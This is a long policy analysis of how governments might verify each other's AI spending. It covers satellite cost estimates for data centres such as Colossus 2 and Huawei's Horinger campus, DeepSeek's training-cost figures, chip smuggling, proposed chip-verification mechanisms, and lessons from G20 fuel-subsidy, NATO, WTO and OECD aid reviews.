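Adding up many sites reduces the error in estimated power, because overestimates at some sites partly offset underestimates at others. For ten similar sites with independent estimates, the error in total power will usually be around 11 per cent. Adding sites doesn't reduce an error in the price per gigawatt, because it affects every site in the same way. The accuracy of a national spending estimate therefore depends more on the price per gigawatt than on the power estimates made by counting fans.

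Construction prices can vary widely. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that PitchBook, a financial data company, saw a draft of the filing in which SpaceX put the cost of its first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's allowance for construction, and using it would cut the $32.3 billion estimate to about $24 billion. PitchBook treated the $2.7 million as the whole cost and calculated that rent from the site would pay for it in under a month, but the figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, which would have cost about ten times as much as the construction.

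A spending estimate must add running costs to capital costs. If Colossus 2 drew 1.2 gigawatts all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $630 million. Servers worth $22 billion that last five years cost $4.4 billion a year, so the electricity price has little effect on the total.

Staff costs could greatly affect an estimate of AI spending, and satellites cannot measure them. According to SpaceX's listing document, the *S-1/A*, its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, so it cost about $9.6 billion to run. That total includes depreciation of the chips, the cost of running the social network X, and an unknown amount for salaries.

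The filing also allows a rough comparison between declared and estimated spending. SpaceX reported AI capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $20.5 billion in all. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Colossus 2 at $18.6 billion as of early April. The two figures are probably this close partly by chance, because SpaceX's covers its whole AI business and may include early payments for chips that arrived later, while Epoch AI's may include equipment bought with loans. Still, if SpaceX had declared $5 billion, the gap would have been too large to explain by differences in method.

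Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt when satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists also found mismatches between announcements and images at Musk's first Colossus site and at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, though its analyst had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the check was not fully independent. Exaggeration by companies that want investors is easier to detect than concealment, because anyone can look at a known address and see that the cooling isn't there. A state under a spending ceiling would want to look smaller, and analysts would have to find the buildings it had left out.

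### Who paid, and for what

The owner of a data centre may not be the one using it. SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, a company that makes coding software. The Decoder reported that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs until May 2029, and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A statistician who added Anthropic's rent to SpaceX's spending on chips would count much of the computing twice.

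Outsiders also don't know how much of the site trains new models and how much answers customers' questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a building, it can remain unknown who uses it and how much of it each user has. The $35.8 billion is therefore an upper limit on what the site contributes to frontier training, and the real figure could be far lower.

Prices are the main problem with Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a large campus in Inner Mongolia that Huawei fills with its own Ascend chips. The physical evidence there is good. The analysts could tell that buildings were in use from the coloured streaks of moving fan blades in the images, water vapour over the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They estimated 170 megawatts of IT power in August 2026. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, described the research in *China tiene la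 energía, pero no los chips*, which mentions a substation with 304 megawatts of capacity and backup generators with 230 megawatts as cross-checks. The cooling system could handle 286 megawatts once a fourth building opened.

The cost estimate of $6.4 billion is much weaker, because it uses the same $38 billion per gigawatt as for American sites. Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, so the estimate implies $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2 by the same calculation. The difference comes entirely from assuming that Chinese equipment costs the same per watt as American equipment, even though Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. It is therefore not evidence that export controls have more than doubled China's costs. Nobody outside Huawei knows what its chips cost, and since Huawei makes them itself, it may never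 have paid a market price.

Satellite images also cannot show how much of a data centre was built with public money. Xataka describes Horinger as part of a state programme to build data centres in western China, but the fans on the roof would look the same whether the government had paid for a tenth of the campus or most of it.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over the cost of an AI model began in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report putting the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the 2022 export rules. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the training would have taken about 57 days.

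Outsiders can check whether that number of hours is plausible. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, for each fragment of text, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage, this comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its top speed in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both fractions are believable, so the reported hours are too, provided that DeepSeek told the truth about the model and the data.

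In January 2025 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times as much. It believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100.

These figures are consistent because they cover different things. DeepSeek's figure is the cost of renting the chips for one successful run, and the company said it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. Buying the 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, before servers and networking. The $1.6 billion covers everything the two firms could use, including chips that served customers or helped the hedge fund trade. A competitor that already had DeepSeek's training recipe could repeat the run for roughly $5.6 million, but a government that wanted a company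 like DeepSeek would have to spend far more.

DeepSeek's figure has better support because the company published its calculation. SemiAnalysis's figure depends on a chip count that outsiders can't check, and it overstates the cost of developing models to the extent that the chips were used for other things. But many commentators made a worse mistake by comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. For a spending agreement, the choice between these definitions of spending would matter far more than any error in reading satellite images.

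DeepSeek has since moved on to much larger projects. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026), it plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, with no current plans to train models on them. An analyst using satellite images would see a huge frontier AI site, but almost all the spending on training DeepSeek's next model might be elsewhere.

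### Smuggled chips and hidden sites

A count of all the chips in a country has to include undisclosed ones. Aqib Zakaria tried to make such a count for China in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. He added up four sources of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
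| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the best of the four because it draws on the sellers' public accounts. Smuggling leaves no such record. For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025, he simulated 200,000 random combinations of assumptions and got a median of 312,000 chips. That was 30 per cent higher than his earlier figure of 240,000, which he revised after news of a court case alleging that executives at the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of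 Nvidia chips to China.

At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the smuggled chips would be worth about $14 billion, with a range of $6 billion to $40 billion. That range is too wide because Zakaria added the two years' low figures together and their high figures together, which assumes that both years' estimates are wrong in the same direction. Even a narrower range would leave billions of dollars in doubt. These figures exclude the smugglers' mark-up. Some of the chips may also not work well in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them.

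Rented chips are the largest source and no easier to count. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use data centres in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies how much of their computing served Chinese firms, but none would answer. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on distant chips because of connection delays. A reader replied that delay should not be an obstacle to training, and that Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad probably matter more.

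In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, his colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing Chinese chatbots, surveillance systems, training runs and other uses require, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match depends on his assumption that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, which he used to scale up a minimum of 558,000. Assuming 10 per cent would give 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million. He considered that whole range possible.

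The Chinese government may have published its own total. Another reader pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That would equal about 800,000 H100s if the officials meant 8-bit arithmetic and 1.6 million if they meant 16-bit. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million, which is close to the 16-bit figure but more than double the 8-bit one. Governments that declare computing power would need to agree on which type of arithmetic to use.

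There is little direct evidence about hidden data centres, but well-hidden sites would leave little evidence. When Epoch AI launched its database, it argued that a large site's cooling equipment is hard to conceal. This is a good argument for gigawatt campuses, but a secret project could use smaller buildings. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion pays for about 260 megawatts, which a government could divide among six sites of 44 megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists considers sites under about 50 to 100 megawatts harder to identify, because they may occupy existing buildings or stand in cities. The smaller sites would have to work together on one model, which engineers are getting better at arranging.

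### What inspectors would check instead

Researchers who design verification for AI agreements mostly ignore money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how to check where chips are, whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run, and whether a state has submitted its real model for testing. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a state can split a project among many sites.

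Scher and Thiergart's simplest proposal is a register in which each government would declare its AI chips. Foreign inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed access, which many would refuse for fear of exposing secrets. It would also depend on stopping smuggling, since inspectors would not count chips that nobody had registered.

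A register shows where the chips are but not what they are used for. To account for their use, the owner could record every chip's working hours, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. The owner would then have to show that the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

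That last step is hard because inspectors could account for nearly all of a site's chip-hours and still miss a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, 10.8 million would remain, almost four times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3.

Another option is to limit what the chips can do. Inspectors could put chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models for users, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need access to the data centres.

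*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, describes six methods that could each provide separate evidence. The table combines them with the physical inspections that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

| Method | What it would check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Number and location of declared chips | Possible now, with access |
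| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready, but depends on staff loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Ready, but people may lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden chips and sites | In use, but hard for others to confirm |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has been doing | Unsolved problems; old chips may need replacing |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Devices and analysis still need development |
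| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the chip use | Sensors and trusted data centres still needed |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a weaker supplement to these methods. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but most of the solutions are still only proposals, and they expect a determined state to evade the technical methods until engineers have built them and tried to break them. Scher and Thiergart also wrote that the vast majority of the approaches needed years of research first. One device, a secure processor that sits beside each chip and monitors it, might take less than two years to design and test.

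Both studies assumed that governments would badly want an agreement. Baker and colleagues also limited their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months. DeepSeek trained V3, one of the best-known models of its time, on about 2,000 chips in about two months, which is near the lower limit of what the study's methods are meant to detect.

### Why convert chips into money at all?

If inspectors can count chips, pricing them seems to add only a new source of error. A spending limit also allows more computing as computing gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the electrical power of the largest site has doubled every ten. These trends imply that computing per watt grows by about 43 per cent a year. If the cost per watt stays flat, computing per dollar grows at the same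 rate and doubles about every two years.

Better algorithms weaken a spending limit further. If improved methods halved the computing needed for a given model each year, the same budget would pay for about 23 times as much progress after three years. It would buy nearly three times as much computing, and each unit of computing would achieve eight times as much. A limit on arithmetic operations would avoid the effect of cheaper computing, but a developer could still do eight times as much within it, so the parties would have to keep lowering that limit as well.

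Computing power is also an imperfect unit. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after US export rules tightened in 2023, does about 15 per cent as many operations per second as an H100, so Chinese buyers' 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than the H100 at answering users' questions. A verifier concerned about training would use the 224,000 figure, while one concerned about how many AI agents a country could run might count each H20 as a full H100, giving 1.5 million.

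The best reason to track spending is that it includes researchers, data and experiments, which chip counts miss. DeepSeek's final run used a small part of the chips its engineers had access to, and the $5.6 million figure for that run excluded the staff and experiments its success depended on. Two countries with equal numbers of chips could have very different programmes if one spent ten times as much on researchers and data. A limit on chips alone would also encourage governments to spend more on finding better algorithms, and that work would show up first in salaries.

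Tracking spending can also reveal a build-up before the equipment is running. SpaceX's AI capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 was about 2.4 times its quarterly average for 2025. Some of that probably paid for the chips that nearly doubled Colossus 2's capacity by June. A government that saw the orders as SpaceX placed them would have had months of warning. The public learned about that quarter's spending only after it had ended, and satellite images had given earlier notice, since builders were clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, eight months before its first chips came online. At Horinger, the gap between clearing land and running the first chips was 20 months. Tracking spending would give the most valuable warning for purchases that need no new building, such as chips for an existing hall or computing power rented abroad.

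Payments are also useful because sellers record them too. To hide imported chips, a government would have to falsify foreign suppliers' accounts as well as its own register. ChinaTalk's estimate of legal purchases is fairly precise because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. If a country registered 200,000 imported chips and the suppliers' records showed 300,000, inspectors would know that 100,000 were missing from the register before they visited any buildings. The check would be weaker for chips that a country makes itself, and inspectors could not expect sales records from smugglers.

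## How do governments review each other's spending, and does it work?

Outsiders can count chips and cooling fans with little help from the government concerned, but to learn who paid for them and why, someone has to ask. Governments already question each other about public money in several fields. In 2016 the United States and China reviewed each other's subsidies for oil, gas and coal, and NATO, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the OECD run their own reviews. These reviews have improved records more than they have changed spending, and governments have reported most fully where they wanted credit for what they spent.

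### How the United States and China came to review each other

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil-fuel subsidies. For the next few years, the only check was a voluntary report that each government wrote about itself. In 2013 the G20 published a method for peer reviews, and the United States offered to go first with China. China quickly agreed, and the two governments announced the review when Vice-President Biden visited China late that year. Liu and Hu, in *US and China ready peer reviews of fossil fuel subsidies*, attribute the speed to the trust that officials had built in an existing dialogue on economic and strategic matters.

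China and the United States agreed terms of reference in July 2014, and their experts spent much of that year and the next on definitions and methods. Each government wrote a self-report that listed and explained its subsidies. For each country, a panel read the report, questioned the responsible officials there and published its own findings. Each government sat on the panel that reviewed the other, and Germany, Mexico, Indonesia, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD took part in both reviews. The two self-reports and two reviews came out in September 2016, around the time of the G20 summit in Hangzhou.

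Ronald Steenblik, then the OECD's leading expert on fuel subsidies, chaired both panels and, according to the Quaker United Nations Office's page *G20 Peer Reviews*, the four later G20 reviews. *The OECD and Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (Skovgaard, 2021) explains that this mattered because the OECD's staff knew far more about the subject than the visiting officials did, so they strongly influenced what counted as a subsidy. They looked for policies, including tax breaks and services sold below market rates, an approach that became the usual standard in later work.

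A different way of measuring subsidies would have given different results. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compares domestic fuel prices with world prices. If a country sells 10 billion litres of petrol at 60 cents a litre when the world price is a dollar, the IEA counts a subsidy of $4 billion. It counts no subsidy if a country charges drivers the full price but gives oil companies a generous tax deduction. The IMF also counts the cost of pollution that fuel prices leave out, which makes its totals much larger. Governments reviewing AI spending would face a similar choice of method, and each would know in advance which one made it look better.

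### What each country declared

Each government chose which subsidies to declare and had wide discretion over what counted as "inefficient". The American list consisted mainly of tax breaks for producers. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed the review a month later and described the three largest. A deduction for the cost of preparing wells was worth about $1.6 billion a year, a deduction for domestic manufacturing $1.05 billion, and an allowance that lowers the tax on oil and gas wells $0.97 billion.

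The review revealed at least five subsidies that the United States had omitted from its earlier reports to the G20, including a rule that lets companies burn off or release natural gas without paying royalties. But American officials still left out some subsidies because they were due to expire at the end of 2016. They also left out a credit for clean-coal plants, arguing that it reduced environmental harm without increasing fuel use. The Center for American Progress thought they should also have included below-market sales of coal from federal land.

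China declared nine fossil fuel subsidies. Liu notes in *China to reform fossil fuel subsidies* that the government carried out its first systematic review of fuel subsidies across departments to prepare the list. Officials admitted that they couldn't estimate the cost of six of the nine, often because they had no data on how provinces and cities applied national tax exemptions. Of the three they could estimate, the largest was help with fuel costs for fishermen, foresters, taxi drivers and public transport companies, at about $15 billion a year, and the smallest was $20 million.

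*US-China Peer Reviews*, by the American environmental group NRDC, puts total fuel subsidies at over $8 billion in the United States and $14.5 billion in China. These totals can't show which country subsidised fuel more heavily. The Chinese figure covers only the three subsidies with known costs, and help with fuel costs accounts for nearly all of it. The three largest American tax breaks total only $3.6 billion, and much of the rest is probably a federal programme that helps poor households pay their energy bills. Neither country's officials had tried to produce a complete total.

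The reviewers could ask questions and suggest where to look, but they couldn't demand documents or add a subsidy to a country's list. They advised China to look for further subsidies in cheap loans, loan guarantees, regulation and provincial programmes. Analysts of Chinese AI spending have had trouble tracking similar sources, since much of the support comes from investment funds and local governments.

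The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Obama administration, praised Chinese officials for admitting the gaps in their data. It had some reason to be generous, because the administration had just finished the review. Officials may admit that a cost is missing because they want to improve their records, but they may also leave it blank to hide something, and the panel had no independent way to tell the difference.

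Reviewers considered what government support achieved as well as its size. Liu and Hu describe an earlier review between Peru and New Zealand, which belong to the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC. Fourteen tax exemptions in Peru's Amazon region cost the government revenue equal to 0.46 per cent of GDP, but growth there was the lowest in the country. The reviewers recommended ending the exemptions and expanding a voucher that helped poor households buy gas. Satellite images could not have supported that kind of judgement. In AI, reviewers could ask whether subsidised computing time had produced any useful research.

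### What followed

Only Congress could end most of the American tax breaks, and it had refused to. The reviewers advised the administration to explain its case to the public better. Two months later Donald Trump won the presidential election. American support for fossil fuels rose by 28 per cent between 2017 and 2019, mainly under laws passed before 1990, according to the OECD and IEA's *Update on recent progress in reform of inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies* (2021).

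One of the laws behind that rise gives a tax credit for enhanced oil recovery, a set of techniques for extracting more oil from a field. In 2016 American officials had listed this credit at no cost, because companies could claim it only if the oil price fell below a certain level, which nobody expected. The figure followed from the forecast, but readers could learn little from it about what the credit might later cost. A government guarantee on a loan for a data centre could also appear to cost nothing until the borrower stopped paying.

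Government support for fossil fuels across the G20 fell only slightly, from $161.8 billion in 2010 to $159.3 billion in 2020, and partly because the pandemic reduced fuel use and prices. The reviews began in 2016 and covered only a few countries, so the lack of progress over the whole decade can't be blamed on them, but there is little sign that they changed the trend.

The G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, scores members' compliance with summit promises as −1 for none, 0 for partial and +1 for full. Its *2016 G20 Hangzhou Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2017) gave the United States −1 on fuel subsidies and China 0. Russia, which had not been through a review, also received 0.

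Six countries had completed reviews by the time of the G20 Research Group and CIIR's *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2021). China, Germany, Indonesia and Italy scored +1, while the United States and Mexico scored −1, for an average of 0.33. The other 14 members averaged exactly zero. The reviewed countries did better, as supporters of reviews would hope, but the difference depends on very few countries, and governments that volunteer for a review are probably keener on reform to begin with.

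Skovgaard credits the 2016 review with a small but significant effect on the Obama administration's reform efforts. Jonas Kuehl of the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation, told The Canadian Press that the reviews had not done much to phase out subsidies but might have helped with transparency and with how governments organise their lists (CFJC Today, *Review of fossil fuel subsidies stalls as Argentina ceased communication with Canada*, 2025). The two assessments are compatible, since Skovgaard was describing efforts at reform and Kuehl was describing results.

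Other governments followed the American and Chinese example. Germany declared 22 measures worth $17.6 billion and Mexico declared ten worth $2.6 billion, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network. Italy, which paired with Indonesia, declared 39 worth more than €13 billion, according to IISD's *All Change and No Change*. Germany, Mexico and Indonesia had all sat on the panels for the United States and China, so they knew what a review involved. The OECD's *Lessons learnt and good practice from APEC‑economy fossil‑fuel subsidy peer reviews* counts 11 such reviews, including four under APEC and one of the Netherlands.

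Then the G20 reviews stalled. Canada and Argentina announced one in 2018 that should have taken about two years. They were already late when Argentina elected Javier Milei president in 2023, and Canada says Argentina then stopped communicating. France and India announced a review in 2019, and it was still at a preliminary stage in 2021. The six completed reviews disappeared from the OECD's website when the OECD replaced some pages, and QUNO put them back online from copies Skovgaard had saved.

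In 2025 the G20 leaders did not repeat their promise on subsidies. IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025) finds more progress in a smaller coalition of 17 countries, whose members commit to publishing lists of their subsidies and plans to end them. Seven had published or updated their lists. The coalition's commitments are stronger, but its members do not include the United States and China, the first two countries to be reviewed.

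### NATO's defence returns

NATO members use a common definition of defence spending, which covers payments a government makes to meet the needs of its own armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance. Military pensions count no matter which ministry pays them, which avoids one of the most common gaps in the reports that governments send to the UN. Each year defence ministries send their figures to NATO's staff, who publish tables of total spending, its share of GDP, and how much goes on equipment, personnel and other broad categories, but don't list AI separately.

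In a separate and mostly secret planning process, NATO staff and the other allies also examine whether each member is building the forces it has promised. The allies set each country's targets by "consensus minus one", so that country can't block the decision on its own. The G20's reviewers had no comparable power. Still, a NATO member that spends too little faces no fine, only pressure from its allies, especially the United States.

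NATO members report reliably, but they still disagree about who has done enough. In 2014 they agreed to move towards spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence within ten years. In August 2025, NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would reach that level that year. SIPRI found that only 23 of the 32 members did, and put Canada at 1.6 per cent and Italy at 1.9. Some of the difference may come from timing, since NATO was estimating a year that had not finished. But SIPRI also leaves out some kinds of spending that NATO includes, so a country close to the target can meet it under one definition and miss it under the other.

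At their 2025 summit, the allies set a new target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Spending that meets the existing definition must make up at least 3.5 per cent of GDP. The rest can go on related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and innovation. SIPRI's Jade Guiberteau Ricard warned in 2026 that this could make military spending harder to distinguish from other security spending, and so make it harder to judge what forces a country has.

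The sums in this second category are large. On SIPRI's figures, 1.5 per cent of Germany's GDP is about $74 billion, almost two-thirds of what the country spent on its military in 2025. A government could plausibly count a new AI data centre as innovation or network protection, and might also present it to voters as an investment in economic growth.

Military spending by NATO's European members has risen quickly, but the reviews do not deserve most of the credit. Germany went from 1.1 per cent of GDP in 2016 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, and Poland from 1.9 to 4.5 per cent. In the meantime, Russia invaded Ukraine and American presidents demanded that Europeans pay more. The returns gave everyone a common set of figures to use in their arguments.

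### The World Trade Organization's subsidy notifications

Unlike the G20 reviews, the WTO's subsidies agreement legally requires each member government to notify the others of subsidies that favour particular companies or industries. Governments must describe each subsidy's form, purpose, duration and cost, and provide enough data for other members to judge its effect on trade. The WTO publishes the notifications, a committee of all the members examines them, and any member can put written questions to another.

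WTO members have a poor record of reporting their subsidies. In recent rounds about half had not reported months after the deadline, and dozens never reported for earlier rounds. Some poorer countries lack the staff to collect the information. Richer countries may choose not to report because a rival can use a notification as evidence in a trade dispute or as grounds for a tariff. Under the agreement, notifying a measure does not settle whether it is legally a subsidy, but the risk remains. According to Skovgaard, OECD officials prefer to speak of "support" for fossil fuels partly because calling a measure a subsidy could cause legal problems at the WTO.

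WTO members face no automatic penalty for failing to report subsidies. If one member thinks another has left something out, it can raise the matter and then report the subsidy itself, which is called counter-notification. In 2011 the United States counter-notified nearly 200 Chinese programmes. China first reported subsidies from its local governments in 2016, almost 15 years after it joined. American pressure may have helped, but the process took years, and the United States had to find the programmes first.

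Most AI spending would fall outside these rules even if everyone obeyed them. The agreement covers trade in goods, so a grant to a chip factory is normally covered, but support for a company that sells access to an AI model over the internet may not be. It also excludes the money companies invest themselves, because it applies only to subsidies.

### The OECD's aid reviews

Donor governments have a much better record of reporting foreign aid. More than 30 of them belong to the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, which has detailed rules on what counts as aid. The money must come from official sources, have the development of poorer countries as its main purpose, and be cheaper for the recipient than an ordinary loan. Members report their spending every year, down to individual projects. OECD staff check the entries against the rules and publish them.

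Every five or six years, each member also goes through a peer review. It writes a memorandum about its aid programme, and two other members examine the programme with support from OECD staff. The examiners visit the capital and usually a country that receives aid, where they can ask local officials and charities whether the donor's account matches their experience. The committee discusses the findings in Paris, publishes them with recommendations, and checks on progress part-way through the cycle. Members take turns as examiners, so a government that asks hard questions can expect hard questions when it is reviewed.

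Donors want to look generous, so when they misreport aid they usually overstate it. In 2013 Richard Manning, a former chair of the committee, complained that France, Germany and the European Investment Bank were counting loans as aid even though they charged more interest than they paid to borrow the money. The next year, members agreed to change the rule. If a government lends $100 million on terms worth as much to the recipient as a $30 million gift, it now counts $30 million as aid. Under the old rule it could count the full $100 million and subtract the repayments in later years.

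A shared rulebook can also permit generous counting. Donors may count the cost of housing refugees at home during their first year as aid, and in 2022 these costs were about a seventh of all reported aid. Anyone can find that figure in the published data and subtract it, so the public can have an informed debate about the rule even when donors disagree.

Better records have not made donors keep their promises. In 2024, only four committee members met the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. The United States dismantled its main aid agency in 2025, and no examiner could have prevented it. China is not a member and doesn't report its aid to the committee, so researchers have to estimate it from press reports and other public documents.

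National audit offices can also work together. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have published joint guidance on auditing machine-learning systems, but it covers how public bodies build and use them. No joint audit of AI spending seems to exist.

### Which features would carry over to AI

| Scheme | Definition | Who asks the questions | What a government gains | Reporting record |
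|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 fuel reviews | Partly left to each government | Volunteer governments, led by OECD staff | Support for reform at home | Six reviews, with incomplete lists |
| NATO returns | Agreed in detail | NATO staff and allies | Credit for spending more | Nearly complete, with disputes over what counts |
| WTO notifications | Set by treaty | Trading rivals | Very little | About half miss the deadline |
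| OECD aid reviews | Detailed rulebook | Two other donors and OECD staff | Credit for spending more | Nearly complete, with some overstatement |

Four schemes are too few to separate the effect of each feature, and they differ in other ways, such as how rich their members are. Comparing the WTO with the other two permanent schemes is still informative. All three have an agreed definition and a professional staff. Only the WTO's members have a treaty obligation to report subsidies, yet the WTO has the worst record, probably because its members can only lose by reporting. The UN also has a common form for reporting military spending, but nobody questions the figures and most governments don't report.

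Governments' desire for credit would help only part of an AI review. A review of safety budgets alone would resemble the aid reviews, including the tendency to overstate spending, while a review of capability spending would resemble the WTO's notifications.

A shared definition may be easier to agree on than it seems, because governments can start reviewing each other's spending before they finish it. The United States and China settled many of their terms during the fuel review itself, though they had a good deal of earlier work to build on. The OECD had held workshops on defining and measuring harmful subsidies since 2002, and its definition drew on earlier work on farm subsidies and on the WTO's rules. The OECD's work on AI investment is much more recent, and its first estimate for the EU was many times larger than an earlier one from the European Commission. Reviewers could avoid some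 of these difficulties by starting with lists of programmes, as the fuel panels did, and leaving the national total until later.

China accepted an OECD official as chair in 2016 although it was not an OECD member, so a secretariat need not be perfectly neutral if it is expert and both sides agree to it. Skovgaard also found that OECD staff were unlikely to publish anything that went directly against the wishes of many member states. China might see this as a serious defect in a review of AI, because most of the countries restricting its access to chips are OECD members. The IMF, which has both countries as members and sat on the fuel panels, might be easier for China to accept, though it has less experience of measuring AI.

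Low military stakes are the hardest condition to reproduce for frontier AI. A list of tax breaks for oil wells has little military value to a rival. NATO members share sensitive military plans, but they do so with countries they expect to fight alongside. The United States and China could still begin with government-funded civilian research, where both already publish some information.

Reviewers could ask about the gaps in those public records. American reviewers could ask how much each of the 33 institutions in China's AI megaproject received, and how much provinces add to national research programmes. Chinese reviewers could ask why the official American total for AI research in 2023 was smaller than the amount the Pentagon alone had planned for 2020. Officials could answer most of these questions without describing any AI models. The answers would not cover company spending, because the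 fuel reviews offer no precedent for questioning private budgets.

Slow reviews would also be a problem for AI. The fuel review took 26 months from the terms of reference to publication, which hardly mattered for tax laws that were decades old. If the computing power of the largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about thirteenfold in that time. Reviewers of AI spending would do better to ask a few questions every year than to write one long report over two years.

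## Can spending on AI safety be verified separately?

Safety spending is easy to verify when a government pays it to a separate body, because both keep a record of the payment. But most work on frontier models happens inside companies, where the same staff and chips can make a model both safer and more powerful. An inspector could confirm how much computing a project used without having a firm basis for classifying the project as safety work.

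### Proposals for a minimum share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper appeared in October 2023, and a journal published it the following year. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Insurance Journal (2023) counted three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate among them.

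Chinese and Western scientists made a similar request that month at the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI R&D to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. Professor Zhang, a Chinese participant, said it was crucial for governments and companies to invest heavily in safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

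A third of an R&D budget could mean very different sums, depending on whose budget it is. A third of the $2.8 billion that the US president requested for federal AI research in fiscal 2026 is about $930 million, while a third of the OECD's estimate for all American AI R&D in 2023 is about €30 billion. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues also described a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. If safety and capabilities each take about a third, the remaining third must go to something else, and an accountant would need to know what that is.

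Later proposals relied less on a single share of spending. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which participants agreed in Venice, urges states to encourage safety institutes, independent audits and research on verification. It also proposes international funds for safety and verification research, which would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI R&D. Contributions to a common fund would be much easier to check than a share of each company's budget, since the fund's managers would know what they had received.

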